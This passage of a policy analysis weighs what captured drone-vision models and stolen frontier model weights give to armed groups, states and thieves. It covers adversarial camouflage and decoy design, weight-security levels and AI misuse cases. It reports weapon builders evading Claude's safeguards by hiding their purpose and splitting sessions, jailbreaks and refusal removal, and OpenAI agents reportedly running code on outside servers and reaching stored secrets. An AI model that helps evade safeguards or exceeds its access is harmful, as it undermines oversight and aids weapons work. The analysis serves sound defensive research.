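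Finally, a copy stays as it was on the day of capture. Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their models because the Russians keep changing their decoys and camouflage. A group whose opponents don't change theirs could use an old copy for years.

### What armed groups have done so far

The most detailed recent record comes from West Africa. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) analysed 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven countries between September 2023 and July 2026. The most advanced group was the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist movement in northern Mali. In March 2026 it sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. Many reports called this a swarm, but 18 people piloted the drones. Lyammouri and Milnes note that the attack does not meet stricter definitions of a swarm, which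 require the aircraft to act autonomously and communicate with each other.

Using Ukrainian training data, Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the attack took 180 practice drones and about 8,600 hours of training, or nearly 480 hours per pilot. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day. Guidance software could therefore save a group like the FLA hundreds of hours of training per pilot. That is probably the best reason for armed groups to want it, although a modest home-made system would save much of that time.

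Other findings from the Sahel suggest less need for AI guidance. Counter-drone defences engaged the attackers in only ten of the 245 cases, so most pilots had no jamming to overcome. In April 2026 two FLA drones reached an army position near Aguelhok despite reported jamming, and the researchers suspect the operators used fibre-optic cable or some other way round it. They conclude that a shortage of drones, more than a shortage of skill, probably keeps these groups from more damaging attacks, and a captured model would not give them more drones. The closest the researchers come to describing AI guidance is a mention of FLA operators "adjusting the lock" on a target between strikes, which could refer to a commercial tracking feature or just to a pilot's aim.

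Myanmar's armed groups have some of the highest rates of drone use in the world. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, attributes the rapid spread of drones to commercial parts, open-source knowledge, informal networks for sharing it and improvised production. In a panel for War on the Rocks, Richard Horsey of the International Crisis Group describes resistance groups that adapt cheap commercial drones and build fixed-wing ones by hand. Neither source attributes the groups' drone use to captured software.

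Terrorists and criminals have used even simpler methods. *On the Horizon*, which covers evidence up to about the end of 2024, finds terrorist drone use close to the level that Islamic State and al-Qaeda reached in 2015–2017, except for the long-range drones of Yemen's Houthi movement. It expects the war in Ukraine to set off a new burst of activity and identifies AI-assisted targeting as one of the risks. In *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, Dass (2026) finds that lone attackers and small cells are turning to commercial drones, 3D printers and online manuals. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (2026) reports that the criminal organisation Comando Vermelho has dropped explosives on police from drones in Brazil.

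No armed group is publicly known to have copied a model from a captured machine and used it in its own weapons. The closest precedent comes from *On the Horizon*, which considers it likely that Hamas learned from Israeli drones that crashed or were shot down in Palestinian territory. This could have helped Hamas re-engineer the technology or develop countermeasures. At Kidal in April 2026, the FLA seized an intact ground control station for a Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drone and held it briefly, but nobody has reported that the group took any software.

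The lack of a known case of a group reusing a captured model is better evidence that groups have not needed to than that they could not. Investigators identify drones from wreckage and video, neither of which would readily show where a detector came from, so a group might already have reused one without anyone noticing. But AI-guided drones became common in Ukraine only in 2025, so few groups elsewhere have had one to capture.

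### Weapon builders who turned to Claude

Anthropic's September report offers another kind of evidence by showing what help some weapon builders asked for. In four of its six conventional-weapons cases, people used Claude to develop weapons software or plan a weapon system.

A cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket with a phone-class computer, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Its members used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. They had it fit an open-source autopilot to the rocket's computer, write control software and run flight simulations. They gave several copies of Claude different jobs, with one writing code and another reviewing it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the cell hid its purpose and split the work across sessions. It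 eventually test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had fielded a working weapon, but the cell had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

The second case is closer to the question of captured models. In May 2026 a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, began work on a swarm of FPV attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team scraped Ukrainian combat footage, rented a graphics processor and trained its own classifier to sort targets into "enemy" and "friendly". It tested the swarm in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. The team claimed to have money from Russian state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic judged that the team was not a state entity,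 though it had ties to a regional university.

The other two development cases came from China. One user drafted a specification for an anti-torpedo weapon's fire control system and an accompanying proposal of more than 200 pages. Another built about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences, and changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. In the remaining two cases, a Russian buyer used Claude to get round export controls, and a Chinese analyst collected public information on microwave weapons, partly to work out how to copy and counter them.

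The Yemen cell was short of engineers, and a captured target detector would not have written the cell's control software or explained why its rocket failed. The Russian freelancers did need a detector, but they made one from public footage. A captured Ukrainian model would have suited them badly because it would have been trained to find the Russian equipment they wanted their drones to spare.

This evidence is biased because Anthropic sees only people who use Claude. A group that had a captured model and competent engineers might never appear in its records. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, stole a drone vision kit and spent days taking it apart, which shows that a state-linked organisation can put real effort into getting other people's vision software. But the cases suggest that smaller groups want engineering help more than any particular model. That help could also make captured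 models more attractive, since an AI system that can fit an autopilot to a new computer can presumably help fit a detector too.

### A comparison of budgets

Nobody has published the cost of recovering and reusing a captured model, so any comparison relies on assumptions. Suppose a group already has a captured drone and employs three engineers for a combined $10,000 a month. It can adapt a public detector or try to reuse the one on the drone.

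| Step | Public detector | Captured model, if readable |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the device and moving the model | none | 1 month |
| Collecting images and training | 1 month | none |
| Fitting it to the group's drone | 1 month | 1 month |
| Field tests | 2 months | 1 month |
| Total | 4 months, $40,000 | 3 months, $30,000 |

The estimate of one month for fitting comes from the upper end of ZIR's experience. The other figures are guesses. Two months of tests is optimistic, since a Ukrainian manufacturer was still unhappy after two years. The table also assumes that half the testing carries over with the copied model, which is generous if the group uses a different camera.

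Reusing the captured model saves a month and $10,000, but only if the group can read it. If the attempt fails, the group has lost a month and still has to do everything in the first column. The attempt is worth making when

chance of success × months that a working copy saves > months spent on the attempt.

Here a working copy saves one month of collecting and training and one month of tests, so the chance has to be above 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. If the group instead needed six months to gather suitable footage, a working copy would save seven months, and a chance above 1 ÷ 7, or about 14%, would be enough. If AI help cut the examination from a month to a week, the first group would need only about a 12% chance. But the same help would probably also speed up labelling and training for a public detector, which would reduce the time a copy saves.

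The chance of success varies widely between machines. A competent team might have better than even odds with a module as open as the Molniya's. Ukrainian products are harder to copy. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts its onboard AI software to stop adversaries from copying it, and that the VGI-9, one of the most widely used targeting systems, requires a PIN code before each mission.

A group also has to pay for its drones. According to Militarnyi, an FPV drone costs about $360 to $450 and an Orange Pi 5 adds $120 to $150, so a hundred equipped drones cost $48,000 to $60,000. With $40,000 for engineering, the whole programme costs about $90,000 to $100,000. A successful copy saves $10,000, roughly a tenth of the total, which would buy about 17 to 21 more equipped drones. If gathering footage took six months, a successful copy would save $60,000, enough for at least 100 more.

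### How much a copy adds for different groups

One view is that this technology has already spread so far that another copied model hardly matters. The free detectors, the cheap computers, the ZIR kit and the freelancers who trained their own classifier all support this view, as does Russia's experience. In its report on the Russian drone industry, CSIS describes the Molniya as a project that civilian engineers and volunteers started at "garage" level before the state paid to mass-produce it. Garage engineers could evidently build a useful aircraft, but this is weaker evidence of who could have trained its targeting software.

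The opposing view is that making machine vision dependable is harder than getting the parts. Two armies with ample money and data struggled with it for well over a year, and a combat-proven model contains the result of that work. On this view, a militia that copies one skips the stage at which it would most likely have given up. The argument holds if the group can reuse the whole machine, with the same camera, computer and airframe, against the same kinds of target. It is weaker the more parts the group has to change, because each change means repeating some of the testing.

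The two sides mostly disagree about how good a home-made detector has to be. A copied military model adds almost nothing for a terrorist cell that wants to attack a crowd or a car, because free detectors already recognise people and cars, and a human pilot needs no detector. Broekaret and Clarke, writing on Islamic State's use of AI for the Hudson Institute, warn more generally against assuming that each new technology will transform terrorism. Cartels gain similarly little from a copied model as long as the police have few jammers.

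A militia fighting a regular army could gain more, particularly if the army jams radio links and hides its vehicles. But the militia would still need a model that recognises that army's equipment and enough drones to run it on. A militia with a state sponsor might get both, but if the sponsor supplied working drones, as Iran has done for Hezbollah, the militia would have no reason to copy a model.

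Among these actors, a poor state probably has the most to gain. It may have engineers, workshops and a steady supply of drones, but no recent war to provide images of a likely enemy's equipment. CSIS warns that countries without such data must plan well ahead to build it up. A captured detector could give such a state a usable weapon months sooner, if it happened to recognise the right vehicles. The labelled footage used to train the detector would be far more useful, because the state could use it for any drone it builds.

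## Judging what an opponent gains by studying the model

An opponent that finds out what makes a captured detector miss can protect its own vehicles from every drone that carries the same model. The problems that make a copy hard to reuse don't apply here, because Russia wants to defeat a detector that recognises Russian trucks even if it recognises nothing else. The opponent's gain depends on how much better this protection is than the best countermeasure it could have designed without the model. Some countermeasures designed that way are quite good.

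### Why weights help

To hide a truck, an opponent has to change its appearance so that the detector's confidence score, which runs from 0 to 1, drops below the threshold at which the machine acts, often 0.5. In general form, it is looking for

δ* = argmax over δ in Δ of E_v [ L( f_θ( v(x + δ) ), y ) ].

Here x is a picture of the truck and δ is a change to its appearance, such as a painted pattern. Δ is the set of changes that someone could make, given the space on the truck and the colours available. The detector f has weights θ, y is the correct answer, and L measures how wrong the detector's answer is. The truck has to stay hidden at different distances, angles and light levels, so E_v averages the error over these viewing conditions, v. The best change, δ*, gives the highest average error.

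With the weights, the opponent can calculate how much the detector's error would rise if each point of the pattern became slightly lighter or darker. It then shifts every point in the direction that raises the error, and repeats. Each round takes about as much computing as running the detector three times. Without the weights, the obvious way to estimate these effects is to change one value at a time and rerun the detector. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used patterns of 300 by 300 points with three colour values each, or 270,000 values. Testing those values one at a time would take about 270,000 runs per round instead of the equivalent of three.

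That comparison exaggerates the value of reading the weights, because there are better ways to search without them. *MEC-Patch* (2026) describes an attack on vehicle detectors that uses only their scores. The method tests 60 patterns, recombines the best ones and repeats this for 80 rounds. With 15 test scenes per pattern, that makes 72,000 runs, which would take 40 minutes on a detector that handles 30 images a second. So an opponent that can run a captured computer but can't extract its weights can still find good patterns. Russian engineers could do this with the Hornet if Kuzyakin's claim is true.

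An opponent that has never possessed the machine can't search this way. It may see whether a drone attacks a disguised truck, but it has to wait for the enemy to send each drone. Usually its best option is to design a pattern against a public detector and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the secret one. In a white-box attack the attacker has the model's weights and architecture, while in a black-box attack the attacker can at most observe its outputs. A rough measure of the marginal gain is how much more often patterns succeed when designed on the secret model itself than when transferred from another.

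Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Model Extraction Attacks* that an opponent with a working replica of a military model also gains secrecy, because they can develop and test ways around the model offline, where its owner can't see the attempts.

### Tests at different levels of knowledge

An early experiment shows that knowing a model's architecture can greatly help an attacker who doesn't have its weights. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) altered pictures to make ResNet18, a common image classifier, give each one a particular wrong label. They succeeded in 14.6 to 25.5% of cases when they designed the alterations on unrelated networks. They then reconstructed ResNet18's architecture from the traffic between the processor and its memory, and built their own networks with that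 architecture. Using these networks to design the alterations raised the success rate to 75.9%.

Part of that rise requires no capture, since Hu and colleagues reached 43% with other public networks from the ResNet family. Someone attacking a drone can often guess the model's family too, because Ukrainian engineers increasingly adapt open-source vision software. The benefit of a capture should therefore be measured from a baseline closer to 43% than to 20%. The experiment also ran entirely on a computer and used a classifier rather than a detector, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often a real truck could fool a drone.

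Two recent studies, *CDUPatch* (2025) and *MEC-Patch*, come closer to what a drone sees because they used visible and infrared images of vehicles taken from drones. The researchers digitally added patterns covering up to 30% of each vehicle and counted how many vehicles the detector then missed. The table gives the average across the detectors in each study, with a separate row for YOLOv11, the newest of them.

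| Test | Random pattern | Pattern designed on another detector | Pattern designed on the same detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CDUPatch*, four detectors | 8% | 51% | 64% |
| *MEC-Patch*, five detectors | 7% | 54% | 74% |
| *MEC-Patch*, against YOLOv11 only | 2% | 38% | 74% |

Access to the right model adds about 14 percentage points in the first study and 20 in the second. A pattern designed on a public detector already hides about half the vehicles, so crediting the full 74% to a captured model would overstate its contribution more than threefold.

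The gap is much wider for YOLOv11, at about 35 points. Patterns designed on older detectors did poorly against it, and those designed on YOLOv8 worked only 36% of the time. An owner whose model differs a lot from public ones therefore loses more from a capture, because opponents have only weak substitutes until they obtain the model itself.

Opponents can also make better use of substitute models by designing a pattern against several public detectors at once. Zhu and colleagues did this for driving systems, measuring each detector by its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as the detector finds more objects and draws fewer false boxes. The SSD detector scored 57 on pictures with a plain grey patch. An older method's pattern, designed on YOLOv5 alone, cut this to 37, and a pattern designed on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together cut it to 32. Some of the improvement may come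 from other differences between the methods. But if patterns designed on public detectors keep getting better at fooling other models, capturing a model will give opponents less of an advantage.

### From the screen to the field

A pattern that works on a screen may not work outdoors, where paint fades, cameras blur and drones arrive from awkward angles. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared the two settings using a detector of cars seen from above. They had access to the detector's weights. On the screen, strips laid around a car cut the detector's confidence by 86% on average, and a patch on the roof cut it by 73%. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better. From about 40 metres up, the detector's score was 20 to 34% of normal for cars with a roof patch and 43 to 75% for cars with strips around them. Woo and Lee suggest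 this is because the roof patch stays in view and moves with the car, while small placement errors weaken the strips. The caption of their outdoor results credits a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so these measurements may not be new.

In the digital test, a roof patch with a random pattern cut the detector's precision score from 56 to 20, and the optimised patch cut it to 6. Most of the drop therefore required no knowledge of the model. *AdvDyn* (2026), which tested infrared patches on pedestrians, reports 81% success against YOLOv5, a rate 41% higher than a plain black patch of the same size achieved. The drone-view studies in the table found that random patterns had almost no effect. The results may differ because the patches covered different proportions of the object, and they leave a wide range of estimates for what an army could achieve with ordinary covers and nets.

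Distance is a more basic problem. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports its strongest physical results at 1 to 1.5 metres. *CDUPatch* reports tests in which drones flew over cars with patterned boards 1.2 metres square on their roofs. The patterns worked at roughly 10 to 100 metres, as long as the car was within about 50 or 60 degrees of the right heading. The Hornet acquires targets at 300 to 500 metres. In an image 640 pixels wide, taken through a lens with a 30-degree view, a 1.2-metre board covers about 14 pixels at 100 metres and 3 at 500. Three pixels can't hold an intricate pattern, so the drone may have chosen its target before the pattern has any effect. A cover that changes the whole outline of the truck could work at that range, but an army has less need of the model's weights to design one.

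In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut out a heat-blocking shape designed to fool a YOLOv3 detector. To measure its effect at different distances, they had a person carry it towards an infrared camera, from 45 metres away to 15 metres.

| Distance | Hidden at threshold 0.5 | Hidden at threshold 0.3 | Hidden at threshold 0.1 |
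|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 100% | 92% | 10% |
| 25–35 m | 88% | 60% | 11% |
| 15–25 m | 31% | 16% | 4% |

An attacking drone flies towards its target, so it passes through each range in the table in turn. If it took one independent look in each range at a threshold of 0.5, the person would have a 1.00 × 0.88 × 0.31, or about 27%, chance of staying hidden. Real looks are not independent, because successive frames resemble each other, but a drone takes many of them. The owner can also lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. Published success rates can also depend heavily on the threshold. An earlier attack that Yong and colleagues reproduced succeeded about 95% of the time at a threshold of 0.8 and 10% at 0.6.

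The best evidence about complete machines comes from cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published methods for hiding road signs against four recent commercial cars. They designed stickers using public detectors, put them on stop signs and 25 mph signs, and drove towards them at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public detector, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded every time, both with the stop sign on the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

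One reason is that cars keep detected signs in memory. After seeing a sign for one second, three of the four cars still had it in memory a minute after the researchers hid it. A sticker meant to hide a sign therefore has to work throughout the approach, while a fake sign has to be detected only once. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some hiding attacks that scored 50 to 90% on the usual measure dropped to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the weights. A weapon that locks onto a target and follows it may behave similarly. If so, a decoy would have an advantage over a disguise, because the decoy has to attract the weapon only once, while the disguise has to work throughout the approach.

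An average over several cars can also mislead. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports consistent success against a commercial car. That is compatible with later failures on other cars, since Wang and colleagues also found one car that two of the attacks fooled every time. An army wants to beat the particular detector used in the drones hitting its trucks, and with a captured drone it can try many patterns and keep the few that work. The gain may be larger in practice than the 14 or 20 points in the digital tests, but nobody has published a field trial that measures it.

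### Class lists, maps and decoys

Some of what a captor learns is useful without any optimisation. A readable class list, such as the one Ukrainian officials say they found on the Molniya's module, shows which objects to hide, move or imitate. Suppose a city can protect 40 of 400 sites that might be targets. If the list shows that the drone looks only for objects found at 50 of the sites, the city can protect 40 of those 50, instead of the 5 or so it would protect by choosing at random.

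Defenders learn less from the target list if they have already worked out the targets from the attacks. Officials in Zaporizhzhia had already noticed a pattern, which the list partly confirmed. The list would have been more useful to them before the first strike. Defenders can also see which vehicle types a list omits. Those vehicles are somewhat safer, although a detector may mistake them for a type on the list.

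Defenders can learn from a captured drone's stored maps that jamming satellite signals will not stop it, and where to move air defences. Most of this knowledge is useful only until the operators load new images. Snow or heavy bombardment may also change the ground so that it no longer matches the maps, without anyone planning it.

Decoys are an old idea, and a captured model gives an army a way to test them before it builds hundreds. Suppose that drones attack whichever object they lock onto first, and that a decoy is w times as likely as a real truck to attract one. With T trucks and D decoys,

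share of drones drawn to decoys = wD ÷ (T + wD).

With ten trucks and ten poor decoys, each a quarter as likely as a truck to be targeted, the decoys draw 2.5 ÷ 12.5, or 20%, of the drones. If engineers can photograph the decoys, run the pictures through the captured detector and improve the decoys until they score as well as trucks, the share rises to 50%. This works only if the software chooses the target. On some V2U flights a human picked the objective before the software took over, so a decoy would have had to deceive the operator too.

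The evidence on how well decoys have worked against machine vision in Ukraine is indirect. Ukrainian engineers would hardly keep retraining their models against Russian decoys and camouflage if the disguises always failed. The Avengers team's choice of hard test cases also suggests that camouflage and nets make detection harder. The Lancet-3 that hit a pile of debris shows that a guided weapon can hit the wrong object even when nobody is trying to deceive it. But none of this gives a success rate or shows that anyone used a captured model to design a decoy. Video of a drone hitting a dummy doesn't show whether a pilot or the software chose the target, and an army with a decoy that reliably fooled an enemy detector would want to keep it secret.

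### How long the gain lasts

The owner can end the opponent's advantage by replacing the model. A small detector takes only hours to train, so computing is rarely the obstacle. Collecting and labeling new images, testing the result and getting it onto the drones take longer. Judging by the time ZIR needs to fit its kit to a new drone, a Ukrainian maker that keeps up with changes at the front can probably release a new version every few weeks to every few months. Old versions also disappear on their own, because an attack drone flies once and units soon use up their stock.

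Weapons in storage may be harder to update. Technicians may have to take a stored missile out of its container and connect it to a computer, and some designs may not allow even that. The computer module in the S-71M missile was about 17 months old when Ukraine announced the find, although the software on it may have been newer. If a country at peace keeps thousands of drones in depots, an opponent could have years to study the model inside them.

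The period in which a countermeasure works against the model it was designed for is

useful weeks = replacement interval − age of the model at capture − weeks needed to field the countermeasure.

Suppose the owner replaces its model every eight weeks. The opponent captures a copy one week after release and takes three weeks to design a pattern, make it and get it to its units. That leaves four weeks to use the pattern before the next replacement. If drones make 100 approaches a week to vehicles with the pattern, and the averages from *MEC-Patch* held outdoors, the pattern would hide 74 vehicles a week. A pattern designed on a public detector would hide 54. Capturing the model would therefore let the opponent hide 20 more vehicles a week, or 80 over the four weeks.

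If the same model sat in stored weapons that nobody updated for a year, the pattern would be useful for 48 weeks and the gain would be 960, twelve times as much. Field conditions would probably reduce both figures. If the owner replaced the model every four weeks, the opponent would have no time to use the pattern.

The opponent's gain depends on how much of the pattern's effect survives the update. The example assumes that the pattern afterwards works no better than one designed on a public detector. If the pattern still hid 64 vehicles in 100, the opponent would keep gaining 10 a week until the next update, which over eight weeks would double its total.

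Several experiments bear on this, though none reproduces a wartime update. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes camouflage-like patterns that researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute for optronics designed on one version of the YOLOv10 object detector and pasted onto the clothes of computer-generated people. The researchers also tested the patterns on YOLOv9, YOLOv11 and YOLOv12. Average precision, which is measured from 0 to 1, fell by a mean of 0.37 across the detectors. The loss ranged from 0.18 for a large YOLOv9 model to about 0.5 for two small models, one of them a YOLOv10. Switching detectors therefore weakened the patterns in some cases and hardly at all in others. Recolouring the same shapes largely cancelled the effect, so mud or faded paint might weaken a pattern more than a software update would.

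These detectors differ in architecture, but an army that updates its model will often keep the architecture and most of the old training images. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that an attack designed on one copy of a file classifier still worked, though less well, on a copy retrained from a different random start. If image detectors behave the same way, a routine update removes only part of the opponent's gain.

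An owner that has seen the fooling pattern can improve its detector by retraining. *IPG* (2025) reports that a detector became more robust after retraining on pictures with fooling patterns in them. In Ukraine this happens informally, since footage of new camouflage goes back into the training data. But this kind of training may also help an opponent that captures the detector. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 network architectures and found that attacks designed on models hardened this way transferred better to other models than attacks designed on ordinary ones. A captured hardened detector may therefore be more useful for designing attacks on the rest of the owner's fleet, and perhaps on the replacement too. The study doesn't test weapons, but it is a reason not to treat hardening as a substitute for protecting the weights.

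### When the captured model belongs to an attacker

Whether a countermeasure increases harm depends on what the model is used for. Defeating the detector in a drone that attacks petrol stations hurts the drone's owner but makes people nearby safer. If Ukraine studied the Molniya's model and found a cheap screen that kept it from recognising propane tanks, an outside observer should count that as a benefit. Russian engineers who defeated the Hornet would also protect Russian drivers, but they would keep supplies moving to an invading army.

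Cars are not usually used to attack people, so a way to hide stop signs from them mostly endangers people. Studying a car's model can still help if the results go to the manufacturer. Wang and colleagues reported their successful attacks to the affected car's manufacturer, which could then fix the weakness.

An attacker's model can also supply evidence about a strike. Code that makes a drone search for propane tanks shows what its developers meant it to hit, which is hard to learn from the damage. With working weights, investigators could also run the detector on pictures of the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, taken from the drone's line of approach. If it picked out a tank every time, the software probably did what its developers had trained it to do. If it picked out a parked van or a crowd, the strike may have resulted from an error that the developers could have found in testing.

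Such a test would not settle everything. The Molniya that killed three people exploded after it failed to get round a building, so the deaths could have happened even with a perfectly accurate detector. The files also don't show who approved the flight. A court would want to know who had handled the module since the crash and whether anyone could have altered it. Investigators can record a digital fingerprint of every file as soon as they copy it, so other experts can later confirm they are examining the same model.

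## Judging what a thief gains from frontier weights

A frontier model can write software, look for weaknesses in a computer network and suggest why an experiment failed, so whoever steals one gets help with many kinds of work. But much of that help is already sold commercially, and some is free to download, so the thief gains only what the stolen model makes possible beyond those substitutes.

### Why the weights are worth stealing

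RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights describes them as the product of everything scarce that goes into training, including computing power, data and better techniques. A rival needs all of these to reproduce the model. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and computers to run the model on. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate that running a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

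The saving shrinks as training gets cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that the computing a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model that cost $78 million to train would cost about $10 million two years later, after three halvings, even if the price of computing didn't fall. The paper also notes that weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. These may stay useful for longer than the model does, because a rival can apply them to its next model. But a rival can also learn techniques from code, documents and conversations between researchers.

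### How well laboratories guard the weights

After interviewing 32 experts, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from exploiting outdated software and stolen passwords to bribery, planted job applicants and armed break-ins. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations. A laboratory with excellent network security may therefore still lose its weights through an employee. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk, but agreed much less about what the most capable states can do.

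RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a later draft of detailed requirements for the highest level. The table gives one typical measure for each level, with the SL5 measure taken from that draft.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
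| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers, and the laboratory logs sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The network has no outside connection |

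The draft standard assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on the operation and have up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", each of which sits inside a single facility and runs only approved code. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing connection would slow a theft even if every other defence failed.

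A limit of 63 kilobytes a second, for example, would make stealing Kimi K2's 2 TB of weights take a year. It wouldn't protect small models, since the 6 MB detector would get out in about a minute and a half. Even with Kimi K2, a thief who rounded the weights to 4 bits could finish in three months. The limit would also restrict legitimate use to about 16,000 tokens a second, at roughly 4 bytes per token, which might be enough for a research team but not for a service with millions of customers.

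The evidence about which security level laboratories have reached is indirect. They are almost certainly not at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues, whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, want to give laboratories the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they find that current AI chips lack some of the protections it requires. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, the barrier that keeps other software out of the memory depends on the host computer's processor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures for protecting their techniques.

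An incident at OpenAI suggests that serious security gaps remain. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents ran code on 41 servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, and also penetrated OpenAI's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. Reaching stored secrets is not the same as copying weights, but intruders often use passwords and keys to get further into a system. A reasonable guess is that the leading laboratories meet most of SL2 and parts of SL3, which would leave their weights exposed to a determined intelligence agency.

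### Known leaks

RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two are Meta's Llama, which spread online in March 2023, and a Mistral model that performed close to GPT-4, whose leak the French company confirmed in January 2024. Outsiders who already had a copy from the developer apparently leaked both models, so neither leak required breaking into a laboratory.

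A theft by an intelligence agency would be much harder to see. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a frontier model would also have good reason to keep quiet, since the laboratory would otherwise look for the intruder. A lack of reported thefts would therefore be weak evidence that no state has stolen a model. It would be somewhat better evidence that no criminals have, because they would probably try to sell the model or demand a ransom.

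### What possession adds to paid access

Anyone with a bank card can pay to use many frontier models, so stealing one adds almost nothing for ordinary work. The thief benefits mainly in work that the developer would refuse to help with or would punish.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the protections that a developer permanently loses when it publishes a model's weights. The developer loses the same protections over a stolen copy. It can't monitor requests, ban users or withdraw the model. Classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, normally run on the developer's servers, so a thief can run the model without them. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, changes the weights themselves, but AISI says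 that anyone who has the weights can often reverse it easily. Reversing it is sometimes unnecessary. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

Anthropic learned about the Yemeni rocket cell and the other weapon builders who used Claude through monitoring. If they had run stolen weights on their own computers, Anthropic would have seen nothing, and its safeguards would not have blocked any of their requests. A laboratory that discovers a weakness in its safeguards can correct its hosted model within days, but not a stolen copy. It also cannot be sure of recovering every copy, even if the police catch the thief.

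Customers can get some of this freedom without stealing the weights. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards on many different requests. It only partly substitutes for stolen weights, because the developer can still notice the misuse and close the customer's account.

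Open-weight models are often a better substitute for stolen weights than paid accounts are. Suppose a group wants to carry out 100 hacking tasks that developers forbid. It could complete 10 with a paid account before the developer bans it, 40 with a free open-weight model, or 70 with stolen weights. The theft gains the group 30 tasks rather than 60, because without the stolen weights it would use the open-weight model instead of the paid account.

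Paid access is no substitute for stealing a model that a laboratory has not released, because the thief would get abilities that nobody outside the laboratory could buy. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as laboratories approach fully automated AI research, the economic value of their best models will come increasingly from internal research rather than from customers.

### Hacking

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break into and move through. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The range requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

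By December, AISI had a much harder range, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to solve it.

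| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Real companies may therefore be harder to attack. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Because a thief can remove them too, the results are a better guide to what a thief could do than to what an ordinary customer could do.

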